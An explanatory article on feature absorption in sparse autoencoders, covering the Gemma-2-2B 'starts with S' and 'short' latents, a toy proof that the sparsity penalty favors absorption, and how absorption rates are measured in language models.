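# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders: distortion or legitimate perspective?

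## Sparse autoencoders, feature splitting and the question absorption raises

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, hoping to break that activity into parts a person can name. Each part is a *latent*, a learned unit that fires on some inputs and stays at zero on the rest. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a sparse autoencoder for Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B and found that latent 6510 fires on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to the word "short" in its various spellings, fires there instead and also supplies the "starts with S" information. Chanin and colleagues called this *feature absorption*.

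Perspectival realists, a school in the philosophy of science, hold that people always gain knowledge from some vantage point, and that it can still be knowledge of a world independent of them. On this view, two sparse autoencoders can both be faithful to a network even if they divide it up differently. Is the latent's failure to fire on "short" a harmless difference of this kind, or is it an artifact of the training method that a reader mistakes for a property of the network, and how could anyone test which it is?

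### Features as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation. This list can be treated as a vector in a space with one dimension per number. Interpretability researchers often assume that each property of the input that a network represents, such as "is in French" or "starts with S", corresponds to a direction in this space. These properties are called *features*. On this assumption, the activation for "short" is roughly the sum of the "starts with S" direction, a direction for the word itself, and directions for any other features present, each scaled by its strength.

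Features would be easy to read off if each had its own neuron, meaning its own entry in the list, but often they don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so a 513th feature has to overlap with some of the others. Overlap causes interference. For example, five directions spread evenly around a plane lie 72 degrees apart, and a reading along one of them picks up about 31 percent of a neighbor that is present at the same time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that a network can tolerate this if only a few features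 are present on any given input, because most of the possible collisions then never happen. Single neurons are still hard to interpret, because each one overlaps with many feature directions.

Researchers now dispute how far this explanation holds for neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames flawed architectures and weak tools for the famous early cases and thinks that people can now understand most neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output rather than what activates them, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression of this kind not in the neurons but in the residual stream, the running total to which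 every layer adds its output. The "short" example comes from the residual stream. The outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on absorption, which can arise with just two features in perpendicular directions, where there is no superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $a$ into a list $f$ with one number per latent, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat a$ of the original:

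$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent fires when its entry in $f$ is above zero. Each latent has one row of the encoder, which determines when it fires, and one column of the decoder, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. The latents together form the *dictionary*, and their number is its *width*. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons.

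Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. In older designs, $S(f)$ is the L1 norm, the sum of all the latents' activations. Some newer designs instead penalize L0, the number of latents that fire. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, training could reduce an L1 penalty by shrinking every activation and stretching the decoder columns to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each column at length one.

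A toy case with two dimensions and three latents shows how an L1 penalty trades accuracy for sparsity. The latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), the same in encoder and decoder. Each has an encoder offset of −0.5, and there is no decoder offset. For the activation (2, 1), the encoder computes 1.5, 0.5 and −2.5, and ReLU sets the last to zero, so two latents fire. The decoder returns 1.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$ is 2, and the loss is 2.5. A perfect reconstruction would need activations of 2 and 1, for an error of zero and a penalty of 3, so the less accurate reconstruction has the lower loss. L1 penalties have this effect in general, and they make even correctly identified latents fire too weakly.

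Researchers usually report L0 as an average over many inputs. The dictionary that contains latent 6510 has a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59, so a token activates 59 latents on average and leaves the rest at zero.

No term in this loss refers to human concepts, so any match between latents and concepts people have words for is an empirical finding. A dictionary of latents nobody could describe could score just as well. The loss also doesn't tie a latent's encoder row to its decoder column, so the inputs on which a latent fires need not correspond to the direction it writes, and in absorption they don't.

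For that reason, the words *latent* and *feature* need to stay separate. A feature belongs to the network, whether or not any latent in the sparse autoencoder tracks it. Bricken and colleagues, like many early writers, used "feature" for both. In that vocabulary, what happens with "short" would be described as "the feature is present but the feature does not fire", which sounds like a contradiction.

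### Checking a latent against a label

The latent's failure to fire on "short" counts as a miss only if there is independent evidence that the activation represents "starts with S". To get such evidence, Chanin and colleagues used *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations with labels supplied in advance. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts of the form "dog has the first letter:", collected the activations at the word (here, "dog"), and trained a probe for each letter, keeping a fifth of the data for testing. Then, for each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

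Precision and recall measure how well such a latent works as a detector. *Precision* is the share of its firings that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the true cases on which it fires. If 100 tokens start with S and a latent fires on 70 of them and on nothing else, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.7. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.82. Latent 6510 had an F1 score of 0.81. The F1 score alone doesn't show which kind of mistake a latent makes, since a latent with a precision of 0.7 and perfect recall would also score 0.82.

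No dictionary in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of dictionaries for the model, matched the probes. Those with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 tended to have latents with low precision and high recall. Absorption is a failure of recall, which makes it easy to overlook. People commonly work out what a latent means by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly. Those inputs can all be S-words, but they don't include the S-words on which the latent fails to fire. Chanin and colleagues worry about this for uses such as monitoring a model for bias or deception, where a detector that misses cases for unexplained reasons is less reliable than it looks.

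A probe can find information in an activation that the network doesn't use. *Ablation* tests whether the network uses a latent by setting that latent's activation to zero, running the rest of the network, and measuring how the output changes. Chanin and colleagues measured the score the network gives to the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25. On "short", ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference far more than ablating any other latent did. Latent 6510 was already at zero, so ablating it would have had no effect.

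### One latent becomes several

Researchers first noticed absorption as an odd form of a known phenomenon. Bricken and colleagues had trained dictionaries of different widths on the same one-layer network and found that a single latent in a narrow dictionary was often replaced by several more specific ones in a wider dictionary. They called this *feature splitting*.

Their best example concerns base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of width 512 had one latent that seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. At width 4,096 there were three. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row. It fired on base64 strings that decode to ordinary ASCII text. Together the three seemed to cover everything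 the original latent had.

The split between letters and digits also matches a difference in the network's predictions. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, merges two neighboring digits into one token, so a lone digit is never followed by another digit. Accordingly, the latent for digits raises the probability of a digit coming next much less than the latent for letters does. The finer dictionary captured a real regularity that the coarse one had obscured.

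Chanin and colleagues found a more ordinary example of feature splitting in their spelling task. One of the Gemma Scope dictionaries has two "starts with L" latents, number 7112 for lowercase and number 7657 for uppercase. A classifier using both was much better at identifying L-words than one using only the better latent, while for the letter N a second latent barely helped. They did not consider the split a defect, because both latents are easy to identify and whether one latent or two is preferable depends on what they are used for.

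### Each width as a vantage point

Each width can then be treated as a different perspective on the network. The dictionary of width 512 has a single category for base64 and the dictionary of width 4,096 has three, and both descriptions can be right. Leask and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that dictionaries of different sizes offer "varying granularities and compositions of features" and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. Part of their evidence is that narrow dictionaries leave things out, though an incomplete description can still be accurate about what it includes. When they added latents from a GPT-2 dictionary of width 1,536 to one of width 768, the latents with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, such as one that fires on the phrase "make sure", tended to improve its reconstructions.

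Bricken and colleagues instead conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of features, which narrow dictionaries summarize. On this view, the unlimited dictionary's vantage point ranks above the others, but the summaries can still be true. No published work seems to apply perspectival realism to absorption, so reading dictionary widths as perspectives in the philosophers' sense extends Leask and colleagues' account beyond what they say themselves.

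Splitting alone does not justify this charitable reading. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents reached a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two for nearly every penalty weight they tried, even though the data had no finer structure to find. The base64 case is persuasive because of the extra evidence about predictions, which the artificial data could not have provided.

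Absorption looks harder to excuse than splitting, partly because splitting leaves a way to translate between the two descriptions. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) expresses splitting as $\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r$, where $\theta$ is the set of inputs on which the broad latent fires and each $\theta_i$ is the set for one of the finer latents. Pooling the firings of the finer latents therefore approximately recovers the broad one. In absorption, the latent for the general concept does not fire on some inputs that belong to the specific one. Pooling would still work for someone who knew to include latent 1085, but its obvious label is "short", which does not suggest that it also carries spelling information about the letter S.

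Another difficulty is that latents 6510 and 1085 are in the same dictionary. The base64 example compares a coarse view with a fine one, but here a single view is coarse for most S-words and fine for "short", and nothing marks the change. Appealing to different levels of detail therefore does not obviously help. The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement because one latent fires where two otherwise would.

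*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues the opposite. It grants that a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short" is unintuitive, but it argues that absorption is simply splitting in which one of the finer categories is "not one of the other low-level categories". On that account, latent 6510 is a working detector for S-words that have no latent of their own, and together with the other latents it covers the letter completely. This rescues the translation, but it makes the category depend on the sparse autoencoder. Unlike "lowercase L", which can be explained without mentioning any sparse autoencoder, "S-words that have no latent of their own" changes its membership whenever a new round of training gives another S-word its own latent, even though the network has not changed.

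## How the sparsity penalty produces absorption

Chanin and colleagues attribute latent 6510's odd category to the sparsity penalty. In an appendix, they prove for a simple case that absorption lowers the training loss. The proof requires no math harder than dot products, but it makes a few assumptions that real training doesn't always meet.

### A proof with two features

Suppose a network represents a *general feature*, such as "starts with S", along a direction $g$, and a *specific feature*, such as "short", along a direction $s$. The specific feature occurs only where the general one does, a relation that Chanin and colleagues call a hierarchy. The two directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation is $g + s$ with probability $p_{11}$, $g$ alone with probability $p_{10}$, and contains neither direction otherwise.

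Two latents cover these features, and a single number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets their weights:

| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $g - \delta s$ | $g$ |
| Specific latent | $s$ | $s + \delta g$ |

At $\delta = 0$, each latent reads and writes only its own feature. Absorption is complete at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent's encoder row fully subtracts the specific feature and the specific latent writes both the general direction and its own. There are no offsets, so a latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder row with the input, or zero if that product is negative.

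On the input $g$, the general latent computes $(g - \delta s)\cdot g = 1$, because $g$ and $s$ are perpendicular. The specific latent computes $s \cdot g = 0$. The decoder therefore returns exactly $g$.

On the input $g + s$, the general latent computes $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent computes 1. The decoder returns

$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s,$$

which is again exactly right. Whatever the general latent stops contributing, the specific latent's decoder column makes up. If neither feature is present, both latents stay at zero.

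Reconstruction would be wrong only for an input of $s$ alone. The general latent would not fire, the specific latent would fire at 1, and the decoder would return $s + \delta g$, which includes a general feature that the input lacks. The hierarchy assumption excludes this input.

Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of $\delta$, but the L1 cost is not the same. It is 1 on the input $g$ and $(1-\delta) + 1 = 2 - \delta$ on the input $g + s$, so the average cost is

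$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

The sparsity penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. In Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, the general feature is present on 25 percent of inputs and the specific one on 5 percent, so $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with complete absorption.

Any positive penalty weight $\lambda$, however small, makes $\delta = 1$ the best choice, because the reconstruction error is zero for every $\delta$. The network's activations are also the same for every $\delta$, so only the penalty favors the absorbed dictionary over the unabsorbed one.

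The same algebra covers several specific features at once. If "short", "small" and "seven" each have a latent, the general latent's encoder row can subtract all three directions, and absorbing each word reduces the sparsity penalty in proportion to how often that word occurs. The general latent is left with the *remainder*, the S-words that have no latent of their own. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* describes this category.

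### Decoder columns of fixed length

The proof omits the usual constraint in L1 training that every decoder column has length one. The specific latent's column, $s + \delta g$, has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which grows from 1 to about 1.41 as absorption proceeds. Some of the reduction in the sparsity penalty could therefore come from this extra length rather than from absorption.

To check, shrink the column back to length one and let the specific latent fire harder to compensate, at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the cost on the input $g + s$ becomes

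$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

This penalty is 2 at $\delta = 0$, about 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ at $\delta = 1$. It decreases throughout this range, so complete absorption still has the lowest penalty. With the toy frequencies, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.27 instead of 0.25, a little under 60 percent of the original reduction.

When decoder columns have length one, the L1 penalty is proportional to the total length of the vectors the decoder adds to reconstruct the input. If $g$ and $s$ are orthogonal unit vectors, two latents that write them separately have a total length of 2, while a single latent that writes $g + s$ has a length of about 1.41.

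Some dictionaries instead leave the column lengths unconstrained and multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its column. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* proves that this has the same optima, up to scaling, so the check applies there too. The paper also shows that, at an optimum, no latent fires only when another is active. This rules out the unabsorbed dictionary, in which the specific latent fires only when the general one does.

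The proof also assumes perfect reconstruction, but latents under an L1 penalty fire too weakly for that. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that with $\lambda = 1$, a latent that should fire at 1 minimizes the loss by firing at 0.5. Absorption still gives the lower loss when this shrinkage is included. With the same $\lambda$, the lowest possible loss on the input $g + s$ is 1.5 for the unabsorbed dictionary and about 1.16 for the fully absorbed one. Designs that reduce shrinkage don't necessarily fix absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats recovering the right dictionary as a separate question from getting the activations to the right size.

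An L0 penalty behaves differently because it counts the latents that fire, regardless of how strongly they fire. At $\delta = 0.99$ the general latent still fires on $g + s$ with activation 0.01, so it is still counted. With the toy frequencies, the average count is 0.30 for every $\delta$ below 1 and 0.25 at $\delta = 1$. Complete absorption still gives the lowest penalty, but partial absorption does not reduce it, so the penalty does not fall steadily as $\delta$ increases, as it does under L1.

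Chanin and colleagues tested a batch TopK sparse autoencoder, which has no L1 term. It keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, so that an average of $k$ latents fire per input. They used twelve perpendicular features. Ten occurred independently on 15 percent of inputs each, a general feature occurred on 40 percent, and a specific feature occurred on 60 percent of the inputs that had the general one. With $k = 2$, a clear absorption pattern appeared. They explain this by saying that absorption frees up latents, which then improve the reconstruction.

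The numbers in this experiment especially favor absorption. An input contains $10 \times 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14$ features on average, which is more than the two latents allowed. Complete absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. The experiment shows that absorption can occur without an L1 penalty, but it doesn't show what would happen if enough latents were allowed to represent the true features.

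### Four features with a known answer

The proof compares hand-written weights. To test whether training would produce such weights, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each, always at strength 1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with four latents on 100 million of these activations, using a very small L1 penalty ($\lambda = 0.00003$).

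When the four features occurred independently, the sparse autoencoder recovered them perfectly. Each feature got one latent, and both the encoder row and the decoder column of that latent matched it. Chanin and colleagues then changed one thing. Feature 1 could now occur only where feature 0 did, although it was still present on 5 percent of inputs. Training produced this dictionary:

| | Fires on | Writes |
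|---|---|---|
| Latent 0 | feature 0 without feature 1 | feature 0 |
| Latent 1 | feature 1 | feature 0 + feature 1 |
| Latent 2 | feature 3 | feature 3 |
| Latent 3 | feature 2 | feature 2 |

The SAE recovered the two independent features intact, and the order of their latents doesn't matter. The other two features show the absorption described in the proof. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post about the same experiments, lists sample activations in which features 0 and 1 were both present. The latent for feature 0 did not fire, and the absorbing latent fired at 1.42, close to the 1.41 that the fixed-length calculation gives for complete absorption.

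In this experiment, feature 0 is present by construction whenever feature 1 is, so the latent for feature 0 clearly misses cases of it. In a real language model, this would be uncertain. The autoencoder had a latent for every feature and the features were not in superposition, so a shortage of room can't explain the misses. The same pattern appeared when the post repeated the test with ten features in nine dimensions, where each feature direction overlapped the others by about 10 percent.

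Absorption damages the general latent's encoder row and the absorbing latent's decoder column. The general latent still writes only feature 0, but it no longer fires when feature 1 is present. The absorbing latent still fires exactly when feature 1 is present, but its decoder column now contains both features' directions. In the proof, complete absorption puts each latent's encoder row at 45 degrees to its decoder column.

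A person's conclusion about a latent therefore depends on whether they examine its activations or its decoder column. The general latent's decoder column is a clean "starts with S" direction, and the problem shows up only in the latent's recall. The absorbing latent appears to fire as a plain "short" detector, but its decoder column contains the extra content.

Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch might help detect absorption, though they caution that the encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons. They also mention letting absorption happen and using it to recover which features form hierarchies. This idea has some appeal because the hole in the general latent reflects the fact that, in the toy data, feature 1 never occurs without feature 0. But a reader who doesn't already know about absorption will conclude that feature 0 is absent when the latent doesn't fire.

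The hole also depends on the encoder and decoder having separate weights. If they shared weights, a general latent that read $g - s$ would also write $g - s$, which would spoil the reconstruction. Sharing the weights removed absorption in the toy experiments, but *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, found that this fails when the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features.

### Partial absorption

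So far the features have always had a strength of 1, and the specific one has never occurred without the general one. Relaxing either condition makes the general latent fire weakly instead of not at all, which Chanin and colleagues call *partial absorption*.

In one experiment they let the strength of the general feature vary around 1 while the specific feature stayed at exactly 1. On inputs with both features present, the two latents fired as follows:

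| Strength of the general feature | General latent | Absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

An absorbing latent has a single decoder column, so it always writes the general and specific feature directions in the same proportion. When an input contains the two features in a different proportion, the general latent has to supply the difference.

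The proportion can be worked out from the activations. A column of length one that fires at 1.27 and supplies 1.00 of the specific direction must also supply about 0.78 of the general one. Adding the general latent's 0.22 gives 1.00, and adding 0.12 gives 0.90, which are the correct strengths for those two inputs. At a strength of 0.75, the absorbing latent alone supplies slightly too much of the general direction, and the general latent cannot correct this because activations are never negative. It can only make up a shortfall, which would explain why the absorbed amount sits toward the low end of the range.

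One consequence is that the general latent's activation no longer measures the general feature. When the general feature occurs by itself at strength 1.00, the latent fires at 1.00. Between feature strengths of 1.00 and 0.90, a difference of a tenth, the latent's activation differs by almost half.

In another experiment, the specific feature occurred with the general one 95 percent of the time and alone 5 percent of the time. With an L1 weight of 0.005, the general latent fired at 1.00 when only the general feature was present and at 0.61 when both features were present. With a weight of 0.02, absorption was complete, and the general latent did not fire when both were present.

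Extending the proof to this case shows why the penalty now matters. Let $q$ be the probability that the specific feature occurs alone. Each such input now comes out with $\delta$ too much of the general feature, which adds $q\delta^2$ to the average error. Absorption still saves $\lambda p_{11}\delta$ in penalty. The sum is lowest at

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2q},$$

or at 1 if this is larger than 1. When $q$ is zero, nothing holds absorption back. When the features are independent, as in the first toy run, the formula gives a $\delta$ of about 0.000005, which is why that run looked like perfect recovery. Absorption is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on how close a pair of features comes to a strict hierarchy and on how heavy the penalty is.

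The formula predicts the amount of absorption less accurately. For the runs with 95 percent co-occurrence, it predicts that about 0.05 and 0.19 of the general feature will be absorbed, but the trained sparse autoencoders absorbed about 0.39 and all of it. The software may weight the two parts of the loss differently from the proof, or training may have stopped at weights that don't minimize the loss.

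Complete absorption has a worse side effect when the hierarchy has exceptions than in the strict hierarchy, where the individual latents are misleading but the reconstruction is accurate. At the heavier penalty, the absorbing latent fired at 1.40 on inputs with both features and at 0.70 on inputs with the specific feature alone. These values fit a decoder column that points along the diagonal between the two features' directions. If so, on an input with only the specific feature, the decoder reconstructs about half of that feature and adds about half of a general feature that isn't there.

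The word "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" and "short" form a strict hierarchy. Many other pairs that people would call general and specific have exceptions, and for those the distortion could affect the reconstruction too.

### Lower loss and actual training

A proof that absorption lowers the loss doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. The proof by Chanin and colleagues compares only the dictionaries on one line, from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, and they say that it assumes a sparse autoencoder with weights of this form. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, cites a stronger result for two nested features, a proof that the best of all possible dictionaries has one latent along the general direction and one along the diagonal, which is what $\delta = 1$ gives when columns have length one. That proof assumes that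 every input gets its best possible activations, which a real encoder may not be able to compute.

Plascencia then trained ordinary L1 sparse autoencoders on a harder problem, with 256 features in 64 dimensions and some features paired in strict hierarchies. Across 200 runs, no sparse autoencoder recovered all the features, and none had a latent that merged two of them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but most latents pointed well away from any true feature, and inputs activated roughly 10 to 28 times the correct share of latents. In a further 3,300 runs with a more usual training procedure, again no autoencoder recovered all the features or merged two of them.

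This limits how far the two-feature results carry over, but it is only weak evidence against the mechanism. In Plascencia's data, a nested specific feature occurs on about one input in a thousand, compared with one in twenty in the four-feature experiment. The saving from absorption is proportional to that frequency, so at the same penalty it is about a fiftieth as large for each pair. The runs without hierarchies also failed to recover the features. If a sparse autoencoder's latents don't match the features, it has no "starts with S" latent that could develop a hole.

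Absorption might also arise without any saving in sparsity. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a loss with only the reconstruction term, where the activation function alone enforces sparsity. They proved that if an encoder can give each general concept, such as "dog", one latent that fires on all its subtypes, then another encoder can move one subtype, such as border collies, to a separate latent and leave the rest where they were. They link such patterns to *partial minima*, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement, so training can get stuck there. They offer this as the reason absorption persists even with careful training.

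The theorem shows that the absorbed pattern is possible, but not that training often ends there. It also treats "dog" as just the collection of its breeds. That can explain the hole in the general latent but not the other half of absorption, since there is no separate "dog" direction for the border collie latent to take over. In Gemma-2-2B, the latent for "short" does carry the spelling direction, and the sparsity penalty explains both halves. Neither the toy experiments nor the proofs can show how common the pattern is in language models.

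## How absorption is measured in language models

To measure how often absorption happens in a real network, researchers need a general feature whose presence they can check on every input. Most concepts are hard to check this way. People can disagree about whether a passage is sarcastic, but not about whether "short" starts with S. First letters also provide many specific features that could absorb the general one, because the latent for any S-word could absorb "starts with S" as the latent for "short" does.

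### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues used tokens made up only of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt gave example words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, before the word being tested. Gemma-2-2B identifies first letters well for both short and long tokens, although it is worse at spelling out longer tokens in full. Its reliability on first letters matters because leaving out a letter that the network itself doesn't represent would not be an error in the dictionary.

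"A is for Absorption" tested every Gemma Scope dictionary for the residual stream with a width of about 16,000 or 65,000, as well as dictionaries trained for the paper on the first eight layers of two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. A dictionary never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so the experiments add its error back in whenever they insert it into a running network. Any change in the output then comes from the ablated latent.

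### Two ablations on "short"

Latents 6510 and 1085 belong to a dictionary for layer 3. The decoder column of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its cosine similarity times its activation, so latent 1085 contributes about as much on "short" as latent 6510 would have.

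In the toy experiments, the absorbing latent's column was at 45 degrees to the general direction. For latent 1085, the cosine is 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, so the letter is a small part of what the latent writes. The cosine is still too large to be an accident, because two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

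Ablating latent 1085 lowered the network's score for S, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 points, while no other latent's effect reached 0.5. But setting latent 1085 to zero also removes much of the information that the word is "short", and the score could have dropped for that reason alone. So Chanin and colleagues took the probe direction out of what latent 1085 writes and ablated only the rest. The effect disappeared, which suggests that, for this word at least, the network uses the letter direction that latent 1085 writes.

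### The absorption rate

One word proves that absorption occurs in a language model, but not that it is common. To count cases, Chanin and colleagues defined an *absorption rate*, which they compute letter by letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. Start with the latent that best identifies it, and add another only if this raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens on which every main latent stays silent although the probe identifies the letter correctly. If there are more than 200, take a random 200 and estimate the total from those.
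3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much ablating each latent would lower the score for the correct letter.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens whose letter the probe identifies correctly}}$$

Suppose the probe identifies 500 S-tokens and the main latent fires on 420 of them. If 50 of the 80 misses have a dominant absorbing latent, the absorption rate is 10 percent, and the other 30 misses remain unexplained.

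The first step keeps ordinary splitting out of the count. The latents for lowercase and uppercase L both enter the main set, so the metric doesn't count it as absorption when one of them doesn't fire on the other's tokens. However, the rule separates splitting from absorption only by how much a latent raises the F1 score. A latent for one word among very many S-words can't raise it by the required 0.03, so latent 1085 stays out of the main set and its firing on "short" counts as absorption.

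Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and they report that any value from 0.01 to 0.05 would work equally well for the gain in F1, 0 to 0.05 for the cosine, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the margin. Most of the evidence comes from the margin. The cosine threshold rules out little by itself, since random directions often come close to it, but they describe it as a filter that takes little compute and spares them unnecessary ablations.

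"A is for Absorption" describes its measured rate as probably an underestimate. The rate leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, because no single one dominates, and cases of partial absorption, where the main latent still fires weakly.

The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. By around layer 18, attention has moved information about the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the network produces its answer. Ablating a latent at the word then has almost no effect on the answer, whether or not the latent has absorbed the letter.

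### How SAEBench changed the measure

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, dropped the ablation. For each token that the probe gets right, they measure how much each latent writes along the probe direction. Let $M$ be the total for the main latents and $A$ the total for the other latents that write along it. If $M$ falls short of the amount in the activation itself, the token's score is

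$$\frac{A}{A+M},$$

and otherwise it is zero. The absorption score is the average over tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues publish one minus this average so that higher is better.

This score counts both kinds of case that the older rate leaves out. In the toy run where the general feature varied in strength, the general latent supplied 0.22 of the general direction and the absorbing latent supplied 0.78, so the score is 0.78 instead of zero. If three latents share the absorbed part, $A$ adds up their contributions. Karvonen and colleagues made the change after inspecting dictionaries by hand and finding some in which most absorption was partial, shared or both.

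The measure also works at every layer. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) applied it to all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and found an average score of about 0.07 in layers 0 to 17 and 0.12 in layers 18 to 25. This supports Chanin and colleagues' belief that absorption continues in the layers they could not test.

This measure no longer provides causal evidence, since a latent can write along the letter direction without the network using what it writes. It also depends more heavily on its settings. Karvonen and colleagues list settings with no minimum contribution, no effective minimum cosine, and no limit on the number of absorbing latents, so any active latent that writes a positive amount along the probe direction counts. With dozens of latents active, chance overlaps alone could produce some score. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders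 for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the benchmark's rule differently. They counted at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1, which together had to supply at least 40 percent of the letter direction. Scores reported under the same name in different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### Width and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, several hundred in all. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear trend across layers. Karvonen and colleagues also found more absorption in wider dictionaries, using Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents for both Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. The same pattern held across the dictionary designs they trained themselves, though only weakly for Matryoshka.

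*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* puts numbers on both trends, using 36 dictionaries trained on Gemma activations. Half are ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, and half are TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token. The criterion is close to SAEBench's, but it requires all the main latents to be silent and a single other latent to supply at least 40 percent of the letter direction. Five of the dictionaries illustrate the pattern:

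| Design and width | L0 | Tokens absorbed | Precision of the first main latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 | 40 | 4% | 0.58 |
| TopK, 65,000 | 40 | 41% | 0.80 |
| TopK, 65,000 | 160 | 3% | 0.42 |
| TopK, 65,000 | 640 | 0% | 0.16 |
| ReLU, 65,000 | 187 | 12% | 0.56 |

At the same L0, making the dictionary sixteen times wider increases absorption tenfold. Letting four times as many latents fire nearly removes it, but halves the precision of the main latent. At an L0 of 640, that latent fires on at least half the tokens starting with each of about nine letters, so it has no gaps because it barely distinguishes between letters. A low absorption rate therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary contains a good "starts with S" latent.

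The rate can also be low for the opposite reason. In the ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9 to 70 percent of a letter's tokens, but no other latent supplied the letter on the rest, so those dictionaries had failed to represent it there. Distinguishing poor recall from absorption therefore requires checking what the other latents write.

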